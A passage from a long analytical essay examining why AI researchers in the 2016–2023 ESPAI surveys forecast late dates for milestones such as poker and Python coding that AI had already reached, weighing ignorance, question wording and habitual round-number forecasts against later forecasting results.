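so nearly three-quarters of such researchers would have answered only about other people's subjects. The roughly 250 people who dated the poker task were a cross-section of the field, in which specialists in games are presumably a small minority. For the median answer to be zero, more than half of that cross-section would have had to know about Pluribus and think it good enough.

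The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years. Pluribus was four years old by then, so many respondents had probably started working in their area after it was announced.

### How well known the results were

Of the three results that came before the 2022 survey, Pluribus was the hardest to miss. *Science* published the paper, Facebook publicised it, and *Scientific American* ran the article Alexander cites, "Humans Fold: AI Conquers Poker's Final Milestone", so people could come across the result without following research on games. Most people then working in machine learning probably didn't miss the story. More likely, many respondents had forgotten it three years later or had still been undergraduates when it appeared.

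Ignorance of the state of the art is a poor explanation for the Python forecasts. Machine learning researchers write a lot of Python, and by the summer of 2022 many of them must have used Copilot or watched a colleague use it. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for the image grouping forecasts, because systems such as UNO appeared in conference papers that few people outside computer vision would have read.

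The median forecast wait was five years for poker and three for each of the others. If lack of publicity had caused the late dates, the wait should have been longest for image grouping and shortest for poker. The mismatch doesn't refute the explanation, since far more authors at these conferences work on images than on card games, and more of them may have heard of an obscure result about images than of a famous one about poker. But it means that newspaper coverage is a bad guide to which results respondents knew about.

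Ignorance of Pluribus also can't explain the length of the wait that respondents forecast in 2022. In 2016, before anyone had built such a program, the median forecast was three years. In 2022 it was five, although even someone who had heard nothing about poker since 2016 would have known that AI in general had improved a great deal, and should have expected a wait of three years or less.

Only 45 of the about 740 respondents had also answered in 2016, according to Alexander. The later group may have known less about poker programs than the earlier one, or taken the absence of news as a sign that the problem was hard. Either way, the argument has to assume more than that respondents missed a news story.

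### What changed after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys provides a rough test of this view. ChatGPT let anyone see a program answer questions, write essays and produce working code, but it did not make poker programs or laundry robots more visible. If respondents gave late dates in 2022 because they had not seen what AI could do, the 2023 forecasts should have been much earlier for the tasks that ChatGPT displayed and about the same for the rest.

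Grace and colleagues found that the expected wait fell by 5.0 years for questions with no definite answer (p = .03), 2.5 years for Python (p = .08) and 1.0 year for poker (p = .37). This seems to be the order one would expect if ignorance had been the cause.

But the p-values test each fall against zero, and the passage of time alone would have shortened the wait by about 1.2 years. The evidence for a fall of more than 1.2 years is weaker. Even for questions with no definite answer, the forecast calendar date may not have moved at all. Writing a bestseller is the only one of the 32 tasks whose whole 95% interval for the fall, from 2.4 to 9.7 years, lies above 1.2.

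Forecasts for some individual tasks also changed in ways that ChatGPT doesn't explain. The forecast wait for a two-legged robot that can beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres fell by 3.5 years (p = .04), more than the fall for Python. With 32 tasks and samples of this size, a few large changes will appear by chance.

Averaging over groups of similar tasks removes some of the noise. In the table, the waits in 2022 come from Alexander's medians, and the falls come from figures by Grace and colleagues.

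| Kind of task | Tasks | Average wait in 2022 (years) | Average fall by 2023 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, coding, translating text, answering questions, explaining game moves | 8 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Playing games and controlling robots | 10 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| All others, including speech, images, music and mathematics | 14 | 6.1 | 1.4 |

The forecast dates for language tasks moved almost two years earlier, while those for games and robots stayed roughly the same. The groups started from almost the same average wait, so a longer initial wait does not explain the larger drop for language tasks.

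The gap of 1.9 years between these two groups has a standard error of roughly 0.7, treating the tasks as independent, so it is probably real. But without two of the tasks, writing a bestseller and answering questions with no definite answer, it shrinks to about one year, which could be chance. Sorting the tasks differently would also change the gap somewhat.

Respondents therefore seem to have learned something from ChatGPT, but this is not yet evidence that they were ignorant in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do things that no public system could do at the time of the 2022 survey, so even a perfectly informed researcher would have moved those dates earlier.

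A cleaner test would use a task that AI had already done by 2022 and that ChatGPT only made better known. Python comes closest, because Codex had been public for a year. After subtracting the 1.2 years that had passed, the forecast date for Python moved about 1.3 years earlier, with an interval from roughly two years later to four and a half years earlier. That interval is consistent with either widespread ignorance in 2022 or none.

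The forecast for the history essay is harder to explain by ignorance. Writing essays was one of the best-known uses of ChatGPT, and by October 2023 practically everyone who published at an AI conference must have known that it could do this. Yet the expected date hardly changed, and a typical respondent probably still expected to wait a year or two.

These respondents must have known about ChatGPT. Perhaps they doubted that its essays would earn high grades, which was reasonable for the original ChatGPT but less so for GPT-4. If so, respondents in 2022 could have known about Pluribus and had similar doubts about it.

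The researchers had noticed the year's progress in general. Their aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and Grace and colleagues found that the fall in the expected wait was statistically significant (p = .0001). In the same survey, the forecast for poker, which a program had mastered in 2019, moved slightly later. This could be because few respondents had learned anything new about poker, or because they had never based their answers on the state of poker research.

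### Authors from different conferences

Grace and colleagues found little difference between forecasts from the old venues and those from the four added in 2023, only about half a year on poker and Python. Two of the new venues, the conferences AAAI and IJCAI, cover all of AI, not only machine learning, and IJCAI hosts the Angry Birds competition. If their authors knew more about games, they might have been expected to give earlier dates for poker.

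So small a difference could still conceal a large one in knowledge. Suppose that a share s of a group knows about Pluribus and answers zero, while everyone else gives a later date. The group's median is then the answer that lies a fraction

(0.5 − s) / (1 − s)

of the way up the list of people who don't know. If 10% of one group know, its median is 44% of the way up that list. If 20% of another group know, its median is 38% of the way up. Those two answers would probably be less than a year apart, although the second group has twice as many informed people. Only when the share approaches half does the median drop to zero.

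The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether expertise helps. Many people publish at several conferences, so where they publish is a poor measure of their specialty, and every respondent was an AI researcher of some kind. But the comparison does make it unlikely that the late dates came from surveying the wrong conferences.

Seniority is no better a measure. Grace and colleagues found that citations and years in the field had no significant effect on forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, but nobody yet knows which of those forecasts are right.

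It would be more useful to compare specialists with other respondents on the tasks AI had already achieved. The survey asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, so one could check whether those who named an area close to games answered zero for poker more often. The preprint doesn't report this. There may be too few specialists for the comparison, because there were only about 250 forecasts for poker, and only half of those were on the form that allowed an answer of zero.

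### Surveys that state the current score

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI researchers know what current systems can do. The closest is a survey described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), which told people the state of the art before asking for a forecast. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered it. Most of the questions about AI's abilities asked people to predict the best score on a particular test by the end of 2025.

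Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, later compared the forecasts with the results. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on several tests, so some rows of the table have two starting points.

| Test | Best score when people answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60; 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
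| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55%; 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%; 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than the 2022 forecasts of when AI would complete tasks it had already completed. Two of the medians were almost exactly right and one was too high. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Respondents knew the starting point, but some wrongly expected labs not to publish high hacking scores.

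A forecast can depend heavily on the best score the forecaster knows of. People who forecast FrontierMath scores before the announcement of o3 knew of a best score of 2%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 had reached by the end of 2024, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, an article on the forum LessWrong. People who answered after the announcement forecast much higher scores. Someone who had missed the news in January 2025 could easily have predicted a score for December that a model had already beaten, which is the same mistake as expecting a poker program in 2027.

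Out-of-date information on the form had a similar effect. Epoch AI found that some respondents who expected slow progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to reason from the 55% score that the survey originally gave them. The form also listed the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, based on an August figure for OpenAI. A better total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

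The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure on the form. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.4 instead would have given about $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Old information explains part of the error, but most of it came from underestimating growth.

The accuracy of the test-score forecasts cannot be credited entirely to the stated scores. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they had chosen to follow AI news. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the ESPAI's aggregate forecast in 2023 was 2047. They also forecast scores one year ahead, which is easier than judging whether a program is good enough to win the World Series of Poker.

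Other recent comparisons concern the pace of progress more than knowledge of the present. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. People closer to the technology expected more of it, perhaps because they knew more about what it could already do. But company leaders also have commercial reasons for optimism.

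The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also cannot replace a quiz on the state of the art. It counts a capability as achieved only if an existing system has it reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, according to a definition quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. An expert can therefore know about a successful demonstration and still correctly say that AI has not achieved the capability.

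An inexpensive experiment, which nobody appears to have run, could separate ignorance from the other explanations. A survey team would tell a random half of its respondents about Pluribus, then ask everyone how many years it will take for AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series. Lack of knowledge would be the main cause if the informed half mostly answered zero and the others did not, but not if both halves still answered five years.

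## The view that the questions misled respondents

On this view, the questionnaire itself caused the late dates. It asked people to predict things that had already happened, without warning them that some milestones might already have been reached. A respondent who knew about Pluribus could still have concluded that the question referred to a harder task and answered "five years."

### What the wording takes for granted

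The fixed-probabilities form of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire introduces the tasks with "How many years until". This wording presupposes that the tasks aren't feasible yet, just as "When will you stop smoking?" presupposes that the listener smokes. A respondent has to reject that presupposition to answer "already".

People often miss a false assumption in a question even when they know the facts that contradict it. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know the story is about Noah. Similarly, a busy researcher who had read about Pluribus in 2019 might have given a number without considering whether AI had already done the task, because the word "until" implied that it had not.

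A more careful reader could go wrong by assuming that the survey team knew the field. Someone who remembered Pluribus would wonder why the team was asking about poker. AI Impacts asked because it wanted to repeat its 2016 questions, but the questionnaire doesn't mention the 2016 survey. The reader might naturally conclude that the team knew about Pluribus and had a greater achievement in mind, such as winning an actual tournament.

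Some of the other tasks encourage this reading. Six of the 32 descriptions mention what existing AI systems could or couldn't do. The Go task, for instance, comes with a note on AlphaGo's training, so anyone who saw it would learn that the team had worded at least one task to exclude a famous success. In 2023, when each person dated four of the 39 tasks, about two in five of those who dated poker would also have seen at least one of these six:

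1 − (32 × 31 × 30) / (38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.41.

The same notes contain a clue that the list was old, however, since none of the papers they cite is later than 2016.

The definition of "feasible" could also have lengthened the forecasts slightly. The correct answer for a task that would take a rich lab ten months is zero, but a hurried reader might count those ten months as part of the wait and answer one year. This mistake adds a year at most, so it can't explain much of a five-year answer.

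### What a respondent could enter

The fixed-probabilities form has no "already done" option. A respondent could enter zero in all three boxes, but there is no note on the form about this, and it is odd to estimate how long it will take for something that has already happened to have a small chance of happening. Respondents could comment on how they had interpreted the questions only in an optional box after the last task.

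Grace and colleagues excluded answers without a numeric year, so anyone who typed "already done" would have been left out of the results. Across all the questions about dates, they excluded 15 answers for lacking a year in 2022 and 95 in 2023. They also excluded incomplete answers (79 in 2022 and 568 in 2023), some of which could have come from people who left a box empty because the question made no sense to them. Together, these exclusions come to 1.8% of the answers in 2022 and 3.7% in 2023, too few to have moved the poker median from zero to five years unless a large share of them concerned poker.

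The fixed-years form is less misleading because 100% is a natural answer for a task that AI has already done, though respondents could also give that answer for a task they expect AI to do soon.

If the words "How many years until" caused the late dates, they should have mainly affected the half of the respondents who saw them. Alexander appears to use that half's answers. Zhang and colleagues list the raw 2016 answers to 20 of the tasks separately for each form of the question. Alexander's 2016 medians match those from the fixed-probabilities form, which used those words, for 19 of the 20 tasks. For the other, StarCraft, his median is a year earlier. If he treated the 2022 data the same way, the forecasts of 2027 for poker and 2025 for Python come entirely from people who were asked "how many years until".

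### How many people answered "already"

Alexander says that a few respondents in 2022 answered zero for tasks that AI had already done, but neither he nor Grace and colleagues give a number. The anonymised answers to the 2022 and 2023 surveys are public, so anyone could count the zeros. The medians show only that fewer than half of the people who answered the fixed-probabilities question about poker, Python or image grouping in 2022 gave zero years as the time until a 50% chance.

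Raw answers from earlier surveys show that respondents could enter zero years and that some did. In 2016, at least one of the 20 people who dated poker on this form entered zero years even for a 90% chance, three years before Pluribus played its matches. In 2019, at least one person did the same for each of three other tasks: folding laundry, translating text and winning at Angry Birds. No grader counts any of these three tasks as met by 2023.

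So the form didn't prevent people from answering "already", and some of those who did were wrong or careless. A count of zeros for poker in 2022 would therefore not reliably measure how many respondents knew about Pluribus. If 10% entered zero for poker and 5% did so for laundry, perhaps only half of the poker answers would reflect real knowledge.

The public data would allow a better test, because the software assigned the two forms at random. If the wording misled people who knew about Pluribus, many of them should have entered 100% three times on the fixed-years form, while few entered zero three times on the other. Some people would enter 100% only because they were confident that AI would reach the milestone within ten years. An analyst could allow for this by comparing the forms for laundry folding too, which had the same five-year median in 2022 but which AI had not mastered. A much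 larger gap between the forms for poker would be good evidence for the presupposition argument.

The earlier surveys give only a rough idea of what this test might find, and their results are mixed. In 2016, the median respondent on the fixed-probabilities form gave AI a 90% chance of reaching the poker milestone within five and a half years. On the fixed-years form, the median chance was only 70% within ten years. The fixed-years form, which presupposes less, therefore produced the later date, although AI had not yet reached the milestone at the time.

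In 2019, when the fixed-years form offered horizons of one, five and ten years, the difference went the other way for some of the easier tasks. At least 11 of the 21 people who saw Angry Birds on that form gave it a 50% chance or better within one year, while only about five of 19 did so on the other form. The horizons offered seem to influence respondents' answers, probably more than the word "until" does.

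### Milestones met just after a survey

Alexander considers whether the poker question was an unfair trick. Experts may have found it so strange to see a finished task on the list that they assumed they had misunderstood. He tests this with the five tasks he credits to ChatGPT. Nobody had publicly done those tasks when the survey closed, so the questions about them would not have seemed strange. Yet the median respondent put them about five, four, five, ten and nine years away. He argues that if people gave late dates even for ordinary questions, strangeness isn't needed to explain the late dates for poker, images and Python.

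Alexander says that ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended. The gap was nearly four months, since the survey closed on 3 August 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The earliest respondents had answered in June, more than five months before the release. These longer gaps don't affect his argument, because the forecasts were four to ten years out.

AI may also have done tasks other than ChatGPT's within months of a survey. The table gives the median wait that respondents forecast on the fixed-probabilities form for each such case.

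| Milestone | Survey | System | Time from the survey's close to release | Median wait forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 2022 | Whisper | 7 weeks | 5 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2022 | ChatGPT | 17 weeks | 10 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2022 | ChatGPT | 17 weeks | 5 |
| Factoid questions | 2022 | ChatGPT | 17 weeks | 4.5 |
| Explaining game moves | 2022 | ChatGPT | 17 weeks | 9 |
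| Sorting long lists | 2022 | ChatGPT | 17 weeks | 5 |
| History essay | 2022 | GPT-4 | 7 months | 3 |
| All Atari games | 2019 | Agent57 | 5 to 6 months | 4 |

Several of these systems may not have met the full descriptions, and ChatGPT clearly managed only one of its five tasks, answering questions with no definite answer. But that task had the longest forecast in the table, so Alexander's argument still holds without the doubtful cases, though it then depends on very few tasks.

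A more serious problem is that anything ChatGPT could do was already feasible that summer, so the correct answer for its tasks was also zero. Alexander says the right answer is three months, which would be correct if the question had asked when the public would see the system.

Under the survey's definition, "How many years until" was as misleading for ChatGPT's tasks as it was for poker. If the phrase leads people to give a positive number without thinking, it would have done so in both cases. Alexander's comparison can't detect that effect because he has no group of tasks without it.

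The comparison is more useful against the idea that respondents recognised a finished task and assumed the survey meant something harder. Only people who knew of a success could have reasoned this way, and ChatGPT's tasks had no famous success. The late dates for those tasks must have another cause, such as respondents underestimating how fast language models were improving. Respondents who had never heard of Pluribus could have given late dates for poker for the same reason.

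Some respondents may still have reinterpreted the poker question. They could not have known about ChatGPT, but they could have known about Pluribus, which should have reduced their poker forecast to zero years. Either most of them didn't know about it or something stopped them from using that knowledge. The ChatGPT forecasts can't show which explanation is right, because they show only how people forecast without such knowledge.

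For the three tasks that Alexander judges AI had done before the 2022 survey, the average median forecast wait fell from 5.8 years in 2016 to 3.7 in 2022. For the five he credits to ChatGPT, which was released after the survey, it fell from 8.0 to 6.7. A public success therefore seems to have shortened the wait by less than one additional year, when it should have reduced it to zero.

The three tasks behind the average differed widely. The wait for poker rose, while the wait for image grouping fell by a year and a half. The wait for Python was ten years in both 2016 and 2019, then dropped to three in 2022, a year after OpenAI announced Codex. Only 11 people gave a date for Python on this form in 2019, and the 2019 test was stricter, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many respondents had noticed what language models could do with code.

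The Python milestone therefore best supports the view that the questions misled respondents. They seem to have known that AI could write simple programs, yet they typically forecast that the milestone was three years away. The question implied that AI could not yet do the task and listed exactly what the system would be given, which could have led them to look for reasons existing systems fell short. This could also explain why the forecast date for the history essay barely moved after ChatGPT appeared.

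The evidence is weaker for poker, because nothing in the forecasts suggests that respondents had noticed Pluribus. The tournament objection doesn't help much, because it would justify an answer of about a year and the median was five years. That median makes sense only if respondents imagined a much harder task or weren't thinking about Pluribus.

### The 2019 forecast for Atari

The 2019 survey avoids some of these difficulties. Its respondents had to say when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", so it didn't matter what a lab could have built in secret. They gave their forecasts for the Atari task five to six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, which Zhang and colleagues count as meeting it. The milestone was therefore still in the future when they answered, and the correct forecast was about half a year.

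Their combined forecast gave the task a 50% chance of being achieved by 2024. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer was four years, and none of the 21 respondents answered less than two. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of success within one year and an 80% chance within five. The forecast wait was therefore about as long as the one for poker in 2022, even though this question contained no false assumption.

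The raw answers also suggest another way the question format can make forecasts later. The earliest answers to the Atari question were one year for a 10% chance, two years for a 50% chance and three years for a 90% chance. At least six of the 21 people gave exactly two years for the 50% chance. Someone who thinks in whole years and wants three rising numbers can't put the 50% chance earlier than two years, because the first number will be at least one.

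People who gave probabilities for fixed dates had no such constraint, and at least four of those 15 put the chance of success within a year at 60% or more. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but this comparison was picked from many. Counting up in whole years could explain a late answer of two years, but not one of four or five.

The late Atari forecast is not evidence that respondents generally date milestones too late. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2019 forecasts implied 1.65 milestones would be achieved by January 2022, with a 95% interval from 0 to 4, and they counted one that had been met. When people date 22 milestones, one or two are likely to be met earlier than forecast even if the forecasts are good. The 2019 respondents had also taken account of progress on Atari, since their forecast was earlier than the combined 2016 forecast of late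 2033.

The next forecast for Atari is harder to defend. In 2022, more than two years after Agent57, the median forecast was a wait of five years, one year longer than before the program existed. The task description had hardly changed, and the task now only had to be feasible, which was an easier test. Respondents who knew about Agent57 may have assumed that "all Atari games" must mean more than the standard set of 57, since the question was still on the survey. But the median would have risen in the same way if they had never heard of the program, or if they answered four or five years for any game that sounded hard.

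## The view that respondents repeat the same distances whatever the year

Ignorance, misleading questions and strict reading could each explain why respondents didn't answer zero, but not why so many wrote five years. Alexander suggests that respondents mostly use the number to express how hard a task sounds. In his example, people say "six years" to signal that a problem looks hard but not impossible, and that they support those working on it. That meaning doesn't depend on the year, so people asked in 2016 would say 2022, and people asked in 2022 would say 2028.

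If respondents repeat the same distances whatever the year, they would give a finished task the same answer as any other task that sounded equally hard. This explanation is mostly compatible with the view that respondents didn't know the task had been done. Those who knew nothing about poker programs had little to go on except a default number, which anyone who remembered Pluribus and thought it good enough to meet the milestone didn't need.

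Very few people answered both surveys, so hardly anyone was repeating their own earlier answer. A habit of giving the same distances whatever the year would therefore have to be one that researchers share.

### Platt's law

Alexander's idea generalizes Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's half-joking observation that people always forecast human-level AI about 30 years ahead. Alexander suggests why 30 years is a comfortable answer. It is too far away for anyone to ask which current research will lead to human-level AI, but near enough that the forecaster need not name an insurmountable obstacle. It is also soon enough that listeners may live to see the date, though the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

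Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) to criticise a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052, 32 years away, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that the comparison does little to undermine the report. A forecast can look 30 years ahead for good reasons, so its length alone doesn't show that habit produced it.

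The law was never exact. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010, only 22 years ahead. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, so the predicted wait fell from 16 years to six.

The ESPAI forecasts for high-level machine intelligence don't follow the law either. The aggregate date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecast distance therefore shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24.

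### Fixed dates and fixed distances

Alexander tested the idea on the 32 narrower tasks by comparing the median forecasts from 2016 and 2022. The forecast dates would have moved six years later if respondents had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, and would not have moved if they had kept to the same calendar dates. The median shift was three years later, so he concludes that respondents were about halfway between the two.

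The poker forecasts don't fit either pattern. In 2016 the median respondent put the milestone three years away, in 2019. In 2022 the median answer was five years, or 2027. Few people gave a forecast for each task in 2016, so the increase may be due to chance.

The other two tasks that Alexander dates to before the 2022 survey fit this view no better as a group. The forecast date for grouping images moved four and a half years later, fairly close to what a fixed distance would produce, but the date for Python moved a year earlier.

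The halfway result also averages quite different movements. Nine of the 32 dates moved by no more than a year in either direction, ten moved five to six years later, and only seven fell between these groups. The other six either moved later by more than a fixed distance implies or moved at least four years earlier.

How far a date moved depended on how distant the task had seemed in 2016, as the averages of Alexander's medians show.

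| Median wait in 2016 | Tasks | Average wait in 2016 (years) | Average wait in 2022 (years) | Average movement of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 13 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 years later |
| Exactly 10 years | 15 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 years later |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 33.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 years earlier |

For the tasks that had seemed closest, respondents did repeat nearly the same distance. Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. When a small sample of respondents happens to give a very short wait, the next sample will usually give a longer one, and very long waits will usually be followed by shorter ones.

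Many of the medians were also round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years and six were exactly ten. The medians for eight tasks went from ten years to five, which moved their forecast dates only from 2026 to 2027. It looks as if respondents were keeping to a date, but they could equally have been choosing between a few familiar numbers and deciding that a task now sounded five years away instead of ten.

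### When the same distance is a reasonable answer

Repeating a distance isn't always a mistake. Suppose someone thinks that a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, with a 50% chance within m years. The chance of success within t years then follows the simplest gamma curve, F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). If s years pass without success, the chance of success within the next t years is

[F(s + t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)] = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

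which is what it was at the start. This person should give the same wait every time, for as long as nobody has done the task.

The median forecast for laundry folding, for example, was five and a half years in 2016 and five years in 2022. The first date had passed without success, so respondents in 2022 had to choose a later one. Five other tasks, including StarCraft and Angry Birds, were also overdue. The later dates are weak evidence that respondents repeat the same distances out of habit, because well-informed forecasters would have moved the dates too.

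This defence fails for poker and image grouping if AI had already done those tasks. But these are only two tasks, and respondents who did not know about the results would give the same answers as respondents who repeat a distance out of habit.

The 2023 survey came fourteen months after the previous one. On its fixed-probabilities form, the trimmed mean wait for a 50% chance fell for 27 of the 32 tasks, and by 1.6 years on average across all 32. The waits would have stayed the same if respondents had kept to fixed distances, and fallen by about 1.2 years if they had kept to fixed dates. So respondents did not simply repeat the old distances, at least in the year that ChatGPT appeared.

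### The order of the tasks

Playing Angry Birds sounds easy, while explaining a program's moves to a layman sounds hard. If respondents' forecasts reflect how hard a task sounds, they will predict progress only where the tasks that sound hard are also hard for AI. This could explain why Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the 2022 forecasts and AI's actual progress.

With only 32 tasks, however, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true figure could be zero or as high as 0.5. A similar calculation on the 2016 medians, using the nine tasks that Alexander counts as met in his 2022 table, gives about 0.26. The 2016 respondents therefore seem to have been only slightly better at ordering the tasks, although their dates were far more accurate.

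### Three dates that came much closer

The forecasts for the hardest tasks are the best evidence that respondents don't just repeat the same distances out of habit. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for proving publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, from 2066 to 2037. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, moved 24 years earlier, from 2051 to 2027, and the date for writing a bestselling novel or story moved 14 years earlier, from 2046 to 2032.

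Someone repeating a fixed distance would have given dates six years later for all three tasks. Respondents must have decided that these tasks were much easier than the 2016 group had thought, and the progress of language models in those years is an obvious reason. These three tasks are also why the mean movement across all 32 was only about one year, compared with a median of three.

The new waits were 15, five and ten years, all round numbers. Alexander's idea fits these answers if respondents moved the tasks from "very hard" to "hard" and then gave their usual number for a hard task. But if tasks can change category whenever AI improves, his idea is hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting in round numbers.

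### How a habit could have made 2016 look accurate

A person who always gives the same distance will be right if the event happens to arrive at that distance. Alexander counts the factoid questions, for example, as solved in 2022. Respondents gave almost the same median wait both times, five years in 2016 and four and a half in 2022, but the first answer missed by one year and the second by more than four.

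Alexander thinks respondents repeated the same distances across the survey. In both rounds, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away and medium-sounding ones five to ten. Those distances were about right in 2016, but by 2022 AI had already done, or was months from doing, some of the medium-sounding tasks.

The main evidence of skill is the Brier score, or average squared error, that Levermore calculated for the 2016 forecasts. Lower scores are better, and the forecasts scored 0.21, while random probabilities between 0% and 100% would have scored 0.33 on average. Even small changes would have made the forecasts worse. Multiplying every wait by 1.2 raises the score to 0.25, and dividing every wait by 1.2 raises it to 0.24.

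A score of 0.21 is less impressive beside a simpler rule. Levermore counted ten of the 32 milestones as met, or 31%. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have scored

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21.

Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, but someone answering out of habit would have come close to it. A respondent who wrote "ten years" for every task, with chances rising along the simple curve above, would have given each task a 32% chance of being achieved within five and a half years, which is when Levermore scored the forecasts. This respondent would have matched the experts without distinguishing between tasks as different as folding laundry and proving theorems.

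The same respondent would have done badly in 2022. Answering "ten years" for every task would have implied that AI would do about two of the 32 within a year, but Alexander counted nine as done by June 2023.

The experts probably had some sense of which tasks were closer, but their score is weak evidence for it. Levermore's shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because that was a single shuffle that scored worse than average. The average over all possible shuffles of his probabilities is about 0.27, and between 5% and 12% of them would score at least as well as the real forecasts, depending on how one treats chances below 10%.

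His method also makes the respondents' forecasts look slightly worse than they were. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted the chance after five and a half years as 10%, when it should have been somewhat higher. This applies to all 15 tasks with a ten-year median.

### The mathematics forecasts in 2026

In 2023 respondents gave two mathematical tasks the longest forecasts on the list. Grace and colleagues report aggregate forecasts of 22 years (2045) for proving publishable theorems and 27 years (2050) for solving a long-unsolved problem.

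AI has since made much faster progress. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists the main results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

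To meet the longer forecast, a system given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, must solve one "without more input from humans". The Riemann proof doesn't qualify because Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem before moving to a setting where he could try to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Navier–Stokes solution would count only if OpenAI's staff did not steer the work after setting the problem.

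The theorem task requires a system to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Releasing 706 results in one month makes "routinely" easy to accept, but solving problems that mathematicians had already posed doesn't show that a system can choose its own.

A strict grader could therefore count both milestones as not yet achieved in December 2026. But the forecasts were about when the milestones would become feasible. The 27-year forecast would be right only if the best-resourced labs needed over two more decades to remove the human guidance from work that AI and mathematicians can already do together, which looks very unlikely.

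An early arrival doesn't by itself prove that a forecast was bad, since a 50% date means an even chance of arrival by then. If the probabilities respondents assigned had risen over time along the simplest gamma curve, they would have given the theorem task a 9% chance of being feasible within three years and the unsolved problem a 7% chance. The two outcomes also aren't independent, because the same advances in AI affect both.

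The theorem forecasts can still be compared with Alexander's idea. The median wait fell from 50 years to 15 between 2016 and 2022, the largest change of any task, and even 15 years was too long. Between 2022 and 2023 the trimmed mean wait rose by only 0.1 years, with a 95% interval from a fall of 7.2 years to a rise of 7.4. A fixed distance would produce this result, but the interval is wide enough to allow a large change in either direction.

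People who followed mathematics closely made similar mistakes much later. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, Williams reports. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Neither forecast came from a quick questionnaire. Progress in mathematics was hard to foresee, so habit isn't needed to explain why the 2023 respondents expected a long wait.

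### What follows for the longer forecasts

Many people care about the ESPAI mainly for its forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, and its forecasts for narrower tasks are the closest thing to a track record for those predictions.

Alexander doubts that respondents had a considered view to report. The 2016 survey described the same event in two ways. Respondents gave 45 years until machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years until machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. He compares this with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. People without a settled opinion make one up on the spot, so small changes in wording have large effects.

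Grace and colleagues found the same gap in 2022 and 2023 and don't know what causes it. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which fits Alexander's view that respondents improvise their answers.

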